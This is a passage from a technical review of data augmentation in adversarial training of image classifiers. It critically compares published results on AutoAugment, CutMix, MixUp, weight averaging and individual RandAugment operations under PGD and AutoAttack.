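$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{2} L(\theta,\,T_i(x)+\delta_i,\,y) + \lambda\,L_{\mathrm{con}}$$

Suppose one copy of a cat photograph is darkened and the other is tilted, with a square missing. If the attack pushes the first towards "dog" and the second towards "frog", the ordinary loss penalises each error separately, and the consistency loss adds a penalty because the two predictions differ.

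Attacked copies are matched because the direction of an attack carries information about the image. In 77.45% of successful attacks, the network predicted the wrong class it had rated most likely on the clean image. A cat that looks somewhat like a dog is usually misclassified as a dog under attack, and that resemblance should survive a crop or a change of colour.

Matching the clean copies, as earlier consistency methods did, raised clean accuracy from 85.41% to 88.01% but lowered robust accuracy under 100-step PGD from 55.18% to 53.11%. Matching the attacked copies raised robust accuracy to 56.38%.

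Most of the total gain therefore came from the augmentation, with the consistency loss contributing 1.2 points. A variant supports this conclusion. When Tack and colleagues added a third copy with only crops and flips to the comparison, much of the overfitting returned, and the final network scored 48.08%, against 52.87% at its best checkpoint.

Attacking two copies also doubles the computation per epoch. Halving the number of epochs to compensate barely lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, from 48.57% after 200 epochs to 48.50% after 100.

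Tack and colleagues did test their complete method with AutoAttack, and the results are much less impressive than those with PGD. The table compares robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the baseline, which is standard adversarial training with crops and flips, and the new method, which combines AutoAugment with the consistency loss. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Baseline, end | Baseline, best | New method, end | New method, best |
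|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.43% | 47.63% | 48.57% | 49.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.85% | 25.38% | 24.55% | 25.52% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 9.63% | 16.03% | 15.69% | 16.90% |

The new method scored 5 to 8 points higher than the baseline's last epoch on every dataset. The fully trained network beat early stopping by less than a point on CIFAR-10 and was slightly worse on the other two datasets. Even its best checkpoint was only 0.14 points ahead on CIFAR-100. The method largely removed the overfitting, but early stopping would have avoided most of the same loss.

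### The re-test under AutoAttack

Tack and colleagues' main evidence on AutoAugment without the consistency loss came from PGD. Li and Spratling repeated the experiment with the same training settings on the PreAct ResNet-18 and a much narrower network, Wide ResNet-34-1. They measured robustness every ten epochs with both ten-step PGD and AutoAttack. Under PGD, AutoAugment overtook the baseline's best result late in training on both networks, as Tack and colleagues had found. Under AutoAttack, it roughly equalled the baseline's best result on the PreAct ResNet-18 and stayed below it on the Wide ResNet-34-1.

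| Network and augmentation | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, best | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18, crops and flips | 48.21% | 42.46% |
| PreAct ResNet-18, AutoAugment | 49.15% | 48.71% |
| Wide ResNet-34-1, crops and flips | 45.11% | 43.84% |
| Wide ResNet-34-1, AutoAugment | 42.62% | 43.28% |

Li and Spratling called AutoAugment's apparent superiority a false security, because its final 48.71% was only half a point above the baseline's 48.21% with early stopping. Both figures are averages of three runs, and the baseline's best result had a standard deviation of 0.57 points across runs, so the difference could be chance.

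How much of the gain was illusory depends on what one compares. Subtracting each baseline from AutoAugment's final robust accuracy gives these differences:

| AutoAugment's final network compared with | Tack and colleagues, 100-step PGD | Li and Spratling, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline at the end of training | +10.3 points | +6.3 points |
| Baseline with early stopping | +2.5 points | +0.5 points |

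The two columns come from separate training runs, so small differences between them don't mean much. Still, about four fifths of AutoAugment's lead over early stopping disappeared under AutoAttack, while more than half of its gain over the fully trained baseline remained. AutoAugment suppressed robust overfitting on this network, shrinking the gap between the best and end checkpoints from 5.7 points to 0.4, but it ended at nearly the same level as early stopping.

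Li and Spratling's other results further weaken the case for AutoAugment. Cutout alone, with 20-pixel squares, reached 49.18% at its best checkpoint, within a few hundredths of a point of the full AutoAugment recipe. AutoAugment was clearly ahead only at the end of training, with 48.71% against Cutout's 47.75%.

The consistency loss may add nothing under AutoAttack either. Li and Spratling trained networks with AutoAugment but without the loss, and these scored slightly higher than the 48.57% and 49.05% that Tack and colleagues reported with it. But Li and Spratling's baseline was also stronger, by two points at the end of training and 0.6 at the best checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the loss helps.

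On the narrow network, ten-step PGD also led to the wrong choice of checkpoint. The epoch with the highest accuracy under PGD scored 42.62% under AutoAttack, below the last epoch's 43.28%. A weak attack can therefore mislead researchers who use it to choose a checkpoint, even if they use AutoAttack for the final score.

Tack and colleagues' measurements suggest why PGD overestimated robustness. Against their complete method, increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered robust accuracy only from 56.51% to 56.38%, so the attack already had enough steps. Replacing cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which directly compares the correct class's score with a wrong class's, lowered it to 52.45%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 48.57%. The drop from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack was 7.8 points, compared with 5.0 for the early-stopped baseline, so PGD on cross-entropy missed more successful attacks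 on the augmented network.

Low confidence may be part of the cause. When Tack and colleagues combined TRADES with a different consistency loss, the network's average confidence on clean images fell to 0.37, while their other networks stayed above 0.56. That network scored 53.58% under 100-step PGD but 43.25% under AutoAttack. The researchers suspected that very low confidence made the network vulnerable to AutoAttack, though they did not test this directly.

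### Why the papers disagreed about AutoAugment

Tack and colleagues believed that their results conflicted with those of Gowal and colleagues because the earlier experiments had used TRADES, which worked poorly with strong augmentation. Their own tests support the second part of this explanation. With TRADES, AutoAugment scored 46.03% under AutoAttack, slightly less than the 46.32% for crops and flips. Using crops and flips for the first 100 epochs and AutoAugment for the rest raised the score to 48.50%.

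The first part doesn't fit the published numbers. The baseline in Gowal and colleagues' augmentation table is 50.80%, the same result they reported elsewhere for standard adversarial training. TRADES reached 51.91% on the same network. AutoAugment's poor result in that table therefore needs another explanation.

The papers may have meant different pipelines by "AutoAugment", as Li and Spratling suspected. Tack and colleagues stated that theirs included flips, crops and Cutout. Li and Spratling built theirs the same way, with the colour-and-shape policy developed for CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues wrote only that they used the default settings. An earlier paper by Carmon and colleagues described adding AutoAugment to crops and flips, but didn't clearly state whether Cutout was included.

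If Cutout was missing, that could matter a great deal, because it supplied about half of the full recipe's gain at the end of training in Tack and colleagues' PGD measurements. It is also unclear whether Gowal and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 policy, because they described AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix as mainly tuned for ImageNet.

Li and Spratling also suggested that networks of different capacity respond differently. This fits their results, in which AutoAugment helped the larger network and hurt the narrow one. Capacity is a less convincing explanation for Gowal and colleagues' result, because their network was larger than the one that AutoAugment helped.

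When the attack and checkpoint are matched, the apparent disagreement over AutoAugment shrinks from about ten points of robust accuracy to less than one and a half. Gowal and colleagues found AutoAugment 0.43 points worse than crops and flips, using early stopping for both and attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. Li and Spratling found it 0.94 points better at the best checkpoints of their PreAct ResNet-18. These results come from two different networks and possibly two different training recipes.

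### Colour jitter and how to read an ablation

Tack and colleagues also seem to contradict Gowal and colleagues about colour. In another ablation, they tested random crops (with flips), quarter-turn rotations, Cutout, colour distortion (jitter and greyscale) and Gaussian blur, alone and in sequential pairs. Crops worked better when combined with Cutout or colour distortion. Tack and colleagues singled out Cutout and colour jitter as crucial and suggested that they helped by adding variety. This was an early form of the idea that Li and Spratling later tested by separating an augmentation's diversity from its hardness.

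The training curves seemed to be even stronger evidence for colour augmentation. When Tack and colleagues added Cutout to crops and flips, the network still eventually overfitted, but it didn't when they used colour augmentation. Yet in Gowal and colleagues' table, colour jitter gave no clear benefit at any strength and did harm at 0.4 and 0.5.

Both results can be right. The pairwise ablation used the network from the end of training, where anything that slows overfitting adds several points. Gowal and colleagues stopped every run early, so their baseline had not lost those points to overfitting. The ablation also relied on ten-step PGD, which had overestimated the benefit of AutoAugment, a recipe that includes colour changes. Gowal and colleagues also used a different pipeline, which always mixed in greyscale images and varied the jitter's strength step by step.

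Readers comparing an augmentation's scores across papers should therefore check which attack and checkpoint each score comes from, and exactly which operations the training code applied. A fair test of colour jitter would repeat the pairwise ablation under AutoAttack, state the jitter strength, and report results for both the best and the end checkpoint.

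## CutMix combined with weight averaging

In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues argued that the 2020 tests did not show the benefit of augmentation because they were run without weight averaging. Averaging seemed to help most when robust accuracy did not fall late in training, as in a run with 500,000 extra images. Augmentation can prevent this fall without extra images, so Rebuffi and colleagues expected averaging and augmentation to work better together than separately. On CIFAR-10, CutMix with averaging raised robust accuracy by about three percentage points over pad-and-crop with averaging.

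### Training and attacks

Most runs used a Wide ResNet-28-10, which has 36 million weights, with a smooth activation function called Swish. Rebuffi and colleagues trained it with TRADES and ten-step PGD for 400 epochs, twice as long as Rice and colleagues had trained, and cut the learning rate to a tenth after two thirds of the run. For an augmented image x′ with label y′ and an attack δ′, the loss was

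$$L(\theta, x', y') + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'+\delta'),\, f(x')\big)$$

The first term is the prediction error on the augmented image. The second is the usual TRADES penalty, weighted by β, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted probabilities f with and without the attack.

They compared pad-and-crop with MixUp, Cutout, CutMix and two related methods, RICAP and SmoothMix. RICAP fills the image with pieces of four training images that meet at a random point, and SmoothMix blends a patch with soft edges into the image. Each CutMix patch covered a random share of the image's area, with every share equally likely.

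They followed the procedure Gowal and colleagues used in 2020, choosing networks with 40-step PGD on 1,024 validation images and running the final test with the combination of Auto-PGD and MultiTargeted.

AutoAugment's lead over early stopping had mostly vanished under stronger attacks, and the same could have happened to CutMix. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore also ran the full AutoAttack on their CutMix network, which scored 57.61%, compared with 57.50% in their own test. It had scored 61.01% against Auto-PGD on cross-entropy alone, so using only that weaker attack would have overestimated its robustness by about 3.5 points. The weaker attack also overestimated the baseline's robustness. On the much larger Wide ResNet-70-16, the overestimate was 2.6 points with CutMix and 2.2 points for the network that Gowal and colleagues had published.

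### The results with and without averaging

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the Wide ResNet-28-10.

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Pad-and-crop | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| MixUp | – | about 55.5% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

The figure for CutMix without averaging is inferred from an ensemble test described below. The paper gives two slightly different figures for MixUp with averaging, and it plots the scores for Cutout, RICAP and SmoothMix but doesn't list them. With averaging, all three did better than MixUp, and CutMix did best. These four patching methods also raised clean accuracy by an average of 1.54 points over pad-and-crop.

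Without averaging, CutMix was about a point worse than pad-and-crop, which agrees with the disappointing results of 2020. With averaging, it was 3.06 points better. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because Rebuffi and colleagues reported standard deviations of only 0.39 points for pad-and-crop and 0.24 for CutMix over ten training runs of each.

The training curves, measured with 40-step PGD, show the source of the advantage. With pad-and-crop, robust accuracy fell as soon as the learning rate dropped, and the averaged network's accuracy fell more slowly. With MixUp, the unaveraged network peaked well below pad-and-crop but did not decline, while the averaged network kept improving and overtook the averaged pad-and-crop network. With CutMix, the unaveraged network reached about the same peak as pad-and-crop and stayed there, while the averaged network improved until the end of training.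 Cutout reached a similar peak but then overfitted.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports the benefit of averaging for more of the methods. Averaging added up to 5.79 points with MixUp and 3.14 with CutMix patches of a fixed size, but only 2.05 with Cutout and 0.78 with pad-and-crop, both of which overfit.

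The network trained without augmentation doesn't fit this pattern. It gained 7.47 points from averaging, more than any of the others, although Tack and colleagues had found that training without crops and flips overfits almost from the start. Its most robust epoch probably came early, while the learning rate was still high and each update moved the weights a long way. Averaging smooths out such jumps, and Gowal and colleagues had seen averaged networks reach about 50% robust accuracy under PGD early in training. Averaging therefore seems to help both early and late in training, and the hypothesis about overfitting covers only the late case.

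Rebuffi and colleagues also suggest that CutMix did better than Cutout and MixUp because it added more variety to the training data. They made 10,000 images with each method and looked for each image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other augmented images. They used a distance based on a neural network's features, which is meant to match how similar two pictures look to people. The nearest neighbour was a training image for 96% of MixUp images, 94% of Cutout images and 84% of CutMix images. Variety can't explain why Cutout did better than MixUp, however, since the two scored almost the same.

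With weight averaging, AutoAugment reached 55.68% and RandAugment 55.46%, below CutMix but slightly above pad-and-crop. In the preprint, both were below pad-and-crop. The published version combined AutoAugment with pad-and-crop and used a different implementation of RandAugment, so pipeline details may have determined whether the two methods appeared to help or harm.

### Averaging as an ensemble

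An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, which helps when the networks are about equally good but make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues proposed that averaging one network's weights over the course of training works much like an ensemble.

To test whether CutMix networks met those conditions, they saved three snapshots of one unaveraged network after 34,000, 36,000 and 38,000 updates, roughly 20 epochs apart near the end of training. The snapshots had almost the same robust accuracy (53.17%, 53.06% and 52.93%). Each misclassified about 4,700 of the 10,000 attacked test images, and on average 888 of those errors, nearly a fifth, were unique to that snapshot. A combined prediction could correct some of these unique errors.

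Running an ensemble of networks on every image takes a lot of computation, and training them adversarially takes even more. In *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020) described a further problem: attacks aimed at single members are too weak against the whole ensemble, but training on attacks aimed at the ensemble weakens its members. They proposed averaging the weights from a single training run as a substitute that takes less computation.

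Averaging weights gives the same result as averaging predictions if the network's output changes linearly with its weights over the range in question. Suppose the snapshots have weights θᵢ and shares wᵢ that add up to 1, and call their average θ̄. Then

$$\sum_i w_i f(x;\theta_i) \approx f(x;\bar\theta) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\bar\theta)\cdot\sum_i w_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta) = f(x;\bar\theta)$$

The middle sum is zero because the deviations from an average cancel out. A single network with weights θ̄ then predicts what the ensemble would, using only the compute needed to run one network.

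Rebuffi and colleagues justified the assumption on the grounds that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. But much of the evidence for this concerns changes to the pixels, whereas the assumption depends on linearity in the weights. The assumption clearly fails when the snapshots are far apart. Just after the learning rate dropped, the averaged network briefly lost accuracy because it combined very different weights.

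They also tested real ensembles, averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks. The pad-and-crop ensemble reached 55.69% and the CutMix ensemble 56.35%. The reported gains over a single network are 1.25 points for pad-and-crop and 3.82 for CutMix, but the comparison looks uneven. The single pad-and-crop score, 54.44%, is the one with weight averaging, while the single CutMix score works out at about 52.5%, far below the CutMix score with averaging. If none of the ensemble members used averaging, pad-and-crop gained 2.03 points. CutMix still gained nearly twice as much, which suggests that its networks differ more in their mistakes. A single CutMix network with weight averaging scored 57.50%, higher than either ensemble.

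The count of 888 errors is weaker evidence, since Rebuffi and colleagues gave no such count for pad-and-crop. Neighbouring snapshots were also 2,000 updates apart, while at their setting of τ = 0.999, about 86% of the weight average comes from the last 2,000 updates. Weights that close together probably share more of their errors than the snapshots do.

Varying the averaging rate τ tested the ensemble explanation more directly. A higher τ makes the average reach further back. With CutMix, robust accuracy was highest at 0.999, the largest value tested, so an even longer average might have done better. With pad-and-crop, it peaked at 0.9925, where a set of weights loses half its share of the average in about one epoch, compared with about seven at 0.999. Longer averages brought in too many weights from different stages of the decline. This pattern is what the ensemble explanation predicts.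 It also means the main comparison, which used 0.999 throughout, probably overstated CutMix's lead a little.

Later work confirmed that weight averaging needs good checkpoints to average. In *MEAT*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained a Wide ResNet-34-10 and measured its robust accuracy with AutoAttack. With averaging alone, robust accuracy fell from 52.79% at the best checkpoint to 49.88% at the end of training. When they added IDBH, an augmentation recipe that Li and Spratling designed for adversarial training, it fell only from 55.72% to 55.70%.

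Hu and colleagues also tried taking the median of each weight across the snapshots instead of the mean, because they believed overfitted snapshots contain extreme values that a mean can't remove. Without the added augmentation, the median gave 55.20% at best and 54.26% at the end. With IDBH, the median's advantage over the mean shrank to 0.4 points or less, so the choice between them matters much less once augmentation has kept the snapshots robust.

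Averaging can fail altogether if nearly all the snapshots are bad. This happens in fast adversarial training, where the model trains on one-step attacks and can suddenly lose its robustness to stronger ones. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), ordinary weight averaging did not prevent this loss, because almost all the weights from late in training were already affected.

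### Weak blending and large patches

MixUp and the patching methods needed opposite settings. MixUp worked best with α = 0.2, where the fainter image contributes less than a tenth of the blend in about two thirds of cases. At α = 1.4, this happens in only about 12% of cases. With weight averaging, MixUp's robust accuracy was 55.61% at α = 0.1 and 55.27% at α = 0.5, but only 53.75% at α = 1.4, which is below pad-and-crop.

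Rice and colleagues had found α = 1.4 best. The choice of checkpoint may explain the conflict. Rice and colleagues chose the setting that gave the highest robust accuracy at the end of training, which favours blends strong enough to suppress overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues stopped early, so overfitting hurt their results less. Their training curves show that the network overfits with very weak blending and underfits at α = 1.4, meaning that it never learns the training images well enough. Weight averaging doesn't explain the conflict, since the preprint found small values of α better with or without it.

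Cutout and CutMix both worked best with patches 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. Such a patch covers 39% of the picture if it lies wholly inside, or about 28% on average, because patches could extend past the edge. (In the preprint, the best width for Cutout was 18 pixels.)

A large patch changes an image drastically, so the amount of change can't explain why strong MixUp was harmful. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore proposed that the difference comes from low-level features, which patching preserves over most of the image but blending does not.

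### Other networks, attacks and datasets

CutMix improved robust accuracy on all six networks that Rebuffi and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, with weight averaging in every case.

| Network | Clean, pad-and-crop | Clean, CutMix | Robust, pad-and-crop | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68% | 83.35% | 52.52% | 54.80% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
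| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 84.89% | 86.18% | 55.13% | 58.09% |
| Wide ResNet-34-20 | 85.80% | 87.80% | 55.69% | 59.25% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

The smallest network, ResNet-18, gained 1.76 points of robust accuracy but lost 2.55 points of clean accuracy. The wide networks gained about three points of robust accuracy and also improved on clean images. ResNet-18 probably lost clean accuracy because it lacks capacity. Small networks already fit adversarial images poorly, and mixing images makes the task harder.

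The Wide ResNet-70-16 trained with CutMix reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a 2021 record for training without extra data and 2.93 percentage points above the previous best. The Wide ResNet-28-10 with CutMix slightly outperformed the Wide ResNet-70-16 with pad-and-crop, even though the larger network has 267 million weights, over seven times as many.

CutMix also improved robustness to attacks bounded in the l2 norm. With a perturbation budget of 128/255, it raised robust accuracy from 72.56% to 76.12% for the Wide ResNet-28-10 and from 74.50% to 76.66% for the Wide ResNet-70-16.

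On other datasets, the Wide ResNet-28-10 improved from 28.75% to 30.50% on CIFAR-100 and from 21.83% to 23.83% on Tiny-ImageNet. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it improved only from 56.83% to 57.32%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Rebuffi and colleagues expected this because SVHN images often contain several digits, but the label names only one. CutMix may paste a patch over a neighbouring digit that the label doesn't name and still change the label.

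### A failed repetition

Other researchers could not reproduce the gain just by adding CutMix to their own training. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with crops and flips had 50.00% robust accuracy against GAMA, a strong gradient attack, while one trained with CutMix had 41.57%. Switching to the Swish activation function and making other adjustments from later work raised the CutMix result to 47.65%, still below the result with crops and flips.

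The lack of weight averaging probably explains part of the deficit, because the baseline's 50.00% also appears in a list of runs made without averaging. But in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiment, CutMix without averaging trailed pad-and-crop by only about one point. The 2022 runs also used a small network, 110 epochs of training, and attacks of only two steps on the training images.

Training length seems to matter by itself. For the 2022 comparison, Rebuffi and colleagues supplied the result for a Wide ResNet-34-10 trained with their CutMix method for 110 epochs. The model scored 57.60% under 40-step PGD, only 0.68 points above a TRADES baseline. When trained for 400 epochs, the same architecture had scored 58.09% under the much stronger combination of Auto-PGD and MultiTargeted.

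## Posterise, invert and solarise: must low-level features be preserved?

To explain why CutMix made networks more robust than MixUp did, Rebuffi and colleagues proposed that augmentations need to preserve low-level features, such as edges and texture, to improve robustness. As further evidence, they trained networks with each of RandAugment's 15 operations separately and found that inverting or posterising the images lowered robust accuracy.

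The experiment gives the rule only weak support. Inverting and very coarse posterising seem harmful, but other operations that change low-level features did no measurable harm.

### The argument from MixUp and CutMix

The rule rests on three claims: that blending destroys low-level features, that patching preserves them, and that patching makes networks more robust.

Blending preserves much of the main image's low-level detail. If the fainter image has a weight of w, no pixel value can change by more than 255w, so a weight below 8/255 keeps the whole blend within the attacker's budget of 8. With MixUp's α at 0.2, which Rebuffi and colleagues found best, slightly more than half of all blends are this faint. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes of that size, so these blends can hardly remove features that a robust network uses. Stronger blends weaken edges but don't remove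 them. An edge 100 levels high in the main image is still 70 levels high in a 70:30 blend, although a similar edge from the other image also appears, at 30 levels.

Rebuffi and colleagues also suggested that MixUp's results were weaker because the network overfits with weak blends and underfits with strong ones, an explanation that doesn't involve low-level features.

Patching preserves local detail outside the patch, and a CutMix patch contains intact detail of its own. But Cutout erases everything under its patch and still did better than MixUp. So an augmentation can evidently remove all the low-level features from a fifth or more of an image, as long as it leaves the rest unchanged.

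Whether patching images together (CutMix) works better than blending them (MixUp) depends on the training procedure. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, which did not reproduce the CutMix result, reports 45.07% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with MixUp and 41.57% with CutMix.

Even if CutMix consistently beat MixUp, that wouldn't establish the rule, because the two methods differ in other ways. For example, CutMix keeps the two classes in separate regions of the image, while MixUp blends them at every pixel. The tests of single operations are therefore more important evidence.

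### Fifteen operations, one at a time

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 with RandAugment restricted to one operation at a time, at two strengths, M = 3 and M = 5. They measured robust accuracy on their validation images and reported how far each result was from the median of all 15 operations, which was 53.61% at M = 3 and 53.81% at M = 5.

Rebuffi and colleagues based their version of RandAugment on timm, an open-source library of image models. The table lists the settings from Wightman (2019), *auto_augment.py*, for timm's "increasing" scale, on which a higher M makes an operation stronger. Rebuffi and colleagues didn't state which scale they used.

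| Operation | Setting at M = 3, then M = 5 | Effect at M = 3 (points) | Effect at M = 5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Factor 0.73 or 1.27, then 0.55 or 1.45 | +0.98 | +0.59 |
| Contrast | Same factors | +1.17 | +0.20 |
| Equalise | No strength setting | +0.78 | +0.59 |
| Colour | Same factors as brightness | +0.39 | +0.68 |
| Translate, horizontal | About 4 pixels, then 7 | +0.78 | −0.39 |
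| Translate, vertical | About 4 pixels, then 7 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| AutoContrast | No strength setting | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Rotate | 9 degrees, then 15 | +0.20 | −0.39 |
| SolarizeAdd | Adds 33, then 55, to values below 128 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Sharpness | Same factors as brightness | −0.39 | +0.10 |
| Shear, horizontal | Slope 0.09, then 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.68 |
| Shear, vertical | Slope 0.09, then 0.15 | −0.59 | −0.10 |
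| Solarise | Threshold 180, then 128 | −2.15 | +0.49 |
| Posterise | 3 bits, then 2 | −0.59 | −4.20 |
| Invert | No strength setting | −6.84 | −5.18 |

A positive figure means that an operation did better than the median operation, but it may still be worse than leaving the images alone. The paper gives no score on the same images for a network trained without any of the 15 operations. Pad-and-crop alone reached 53.66% on the test images without weight averaging, which is close to both medians, but the paper doesn't specify which attack it used for the 15 operations or whether it averaged the weights.

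The validation set was also small, with only 1,024 images, so one image is worth about 0.1 points. Contrast's gain of 1.17 points amounts to 12 images, and invert's loss of 6.84 points to 70. For a robust accuracy p of about 54%, the standard error from the choice of images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.54\times 0.46}{1024}} \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

Apart from invert, posterise and solarise, every operation was within 1.2 points of the median. Equalise, colour, contrast and brightness were above the median at both strengths, but chance could explain most of this overlap. Seven of the 15 operations were above the median at each strength, and two unrelated sets of seven would share about three operations on average.

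The standard error may be slightly too large for comparing the operations with one another. The results for the 12 harmless operations vary by only about half a point, probably because Rebuffi and colleagues tested every network on the same images and, under their usual protocol, also used those images to choose the best epoch. Solarise's loss of 2.15 points at M = 3 looks real compared with that variation, but could be chance compared with the standard error of 1.6 points. Invert at both strengths and posterise at M = 5 stand out by either measure.

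Invert, equalise and AutoContrast have no strength setting in timm, so if Rebuffi and colleagues followed its code, the two columns for these operations are repeat runs of the same experiment and give another check on the noise. Equalise scored almost exactly the same both times and AutoContrast differed by 0.6 points, but invert scored 46.8% in one run and 48.6% in the other.

### Posterising to 3 bits and to 2

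Posterising to b bits rounds each pixel value down to a multiple of 2^(8−b), so the value falls by at most 2^(8−b) − 1. The table shows the result for the orange pixel from earlier, (200, 120, 46).

| Bits kept | Levels per channel | Largest change | Average change | (200, 120, 46) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 7 | 3.5 | (200, 120, 40) |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 7.5 | (192, 112, 32) |
| 3 | 8 | 31 | 15.5 | (192, 96, 32) |
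| 2 | 4 | 63 | 31.5 | (192, 64, 0) |

Posterising to 5 bits changes no pixel value by more than the attacker's budget of 8. At 4 bits, the largest change is almost twice that budget, and at 2 bits it is almost eight times. Coarse posterising erases real gradations and creates false edges. At 2 bits, a sky that brightens smoothly from 130 to 190 becomes a flat area of 128, and two neighbouring pixels with the values 127 and 128 end up 64 levels apart.

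Wightman's code has three posterise scales, and they disagree about what M means:

- The default scale keeps 1 bit at M = 3 and 2 bits at M = 5.
- The increasing scale keeps 3 bits and then 2.
- The scale from the original AutoAugment paper keeps 5 bits and then 6.

The increasing scale fits the results best. On the default scale, posterising to 1 bit would have caused a drop of only 0.59 points, and the milder 2-bit version a drop of 4.20. On the AutoAugment scale, changes of at most 3 levels would have caused a drop of 4.20 points. Rebuffi and colleagues also wrote that they preferred timm because a small M in RandAugment's original code could make operations like posterise very strong. The default scale has that problem, since at M = 1 it keeps no bits and turns the image black.

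The choice of scale affects other rows too. On timm's default scale, colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness all have a factor of 1 at M = 5, which leaves the image unchanged. If that scale was used, their small gains at M = 5 would come from four repeat measurements of a network trained without any of the 15 operations.

If the increasing scale is the right one, the harm came from the strength of the posterising. At 3 bits, posterising moved pixel values by up to 31 levels, almost four times the attacker's budget, and by nearly twice the budget on average. The network still scored just 0.59 points below the median, a difference of six images. Going from 3 bits to 2 lowered the score by another 3.6 points. If augmentations strictly had to preserve low-level features, we would expect clear harm at 3 bits, where gradations up to 31 levels wide can disappear.

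A better test would train networks with posterising at every depth from 7 bits down to 2, train another without posterising, and evaluate them all on the full 10,000 test images. The milder settings would probably do little harm, but they might not help either, since posterising to 5 bits or more only makes changes that adversarial training already covers.

### Solarise and invert

Solarising seems to behave strangely, with a loss at M = 3 but a small gain at M = 5, even though the stronger setting changes more pixels. On the increasing scale, solarising inverts values of 180 or more at M = 3 and values of 128 or more at M = 5.

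The tone curve may explain this. With a threshold of 180, a pixel at 179 stays as it is, but one at 180 becomes 75, so a smooth highlight that crosses the threshold gets a false edge 104 levels high. The default scale's threshold at M = 3 is 76, which also produces a jump of 104 levels. With a threshold of 128, a pixel at 127 stays the same and one at 128 becomes 127, so solarising folds the bright half of the range onto the dark half but keeps smooth areas smooth.

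This does not support Rebuffi and colleagues' rule, because false edges are not reliably harmful. SolarizeAdd also creates them, but it scored only 0.20 points below the median. At M = 5, it raises a value of 127 to 182 and leaves 128 unchanged, which makes a false edge 54 levels high. Solarising at 128 loses information, because a value of 155 becomes 100 and can no longer be told apart from an original 100, but it did no measurable harm either.

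Invert creates the opposite problem for the rule, because it was the most harmful of the 15 operations but adds no false edges and loses no information. It destroys low-level features only if these include the direction of edges and the colours themselves. Solarising at 128 also reverses edges and changes colours in the bright parts of an image, yet it scored slightly above the median.

Networks depend on these tonal properties. *Don't Look into the Sun* (2023) attacked image classifiers by solarising their input images, and found that normally trained networks were highly vulnerable even though the overall shapes survived. Networks trained on solarised images did better, but still lost accuracy. A network trained on negatives therefore has to learn a second set of colours and edge directions for each class, which it will never need at test time.

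That extra work is a particular problem in adversarial training, because the networks already have trouble fitting the attacked images. Invert also adds almost no variety, since each photograph has only one negative. Wasted capacity and a poor match with the test images can explain the loss, even if the negatives preserve every feature that matters for recognising the object.

The share of negatives in training would matter too. By default, timm gives each operation it draws a 50% chance of being applied. Rebuffi and colleagues don't mention this setting, but they probably left some images unchanged, because a network trained only on negatives would surely lose more than 5 to 7 points on ordinary photographs.

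### RandAugment without the three operations

Rebuffi and colleagues then removed invert, posterise and solarise from RandAugment's pool. They tried one to three operations per image at four strengths, giving 12 combinations, and used weight averaging. The table compares the best results on the CIFAR-10 test images.

| Augmentation, with weight averaging | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
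| RandAugment, all 15 operations | 86.65% | 55.46% |
| RandAugment, 12 operations | 86.30% | 56.51% |
| CutMix | 86.22% | 57.50% |
| CutMix with RandAugment, 12 operations | – | 58.09% |

The shorter list raised robust accuracy by 1.05 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.35. This result is better evidence than the separate tests because it comes from ten times as many images and a stronger attack. The gain is more than twice the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.39 points that Rebuffi and colleagues measured for pad-and-crop. It confirms that at least one of the three operations was harmful at the strengths tested.

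The gain from removing posterise, invert and solarise together doesn't show which of them was most harmful. When each was tested separately, the average loss over both strengths was 6.0 points for invert, 2.4 for posterise and 0.8 for solarise. Invert accounts for about two thirds of their combined loss, so removing it alone might have given most of the gain. Posterise could perhaps have stayed in the pool at a milder setting.

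The shorter list does not strictly preserve low-level features either. In a hazy picture whose pixel values lie between 100 and 150, equalise stretches the differences between neighbouring pixels about fivefold. Contrast, brightness and AutoContrast also change the size of local differences, and SolarizeAdd breaks smooth gradations. The colour operation makes colours duller or more vivid. Moderate colour jitter, which includes such changes, made little difference to robust accuracy in Gowal and colleagues' tests. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* claims that augmentations which change low-level statistics can improve robustness if the training method handles them properly.

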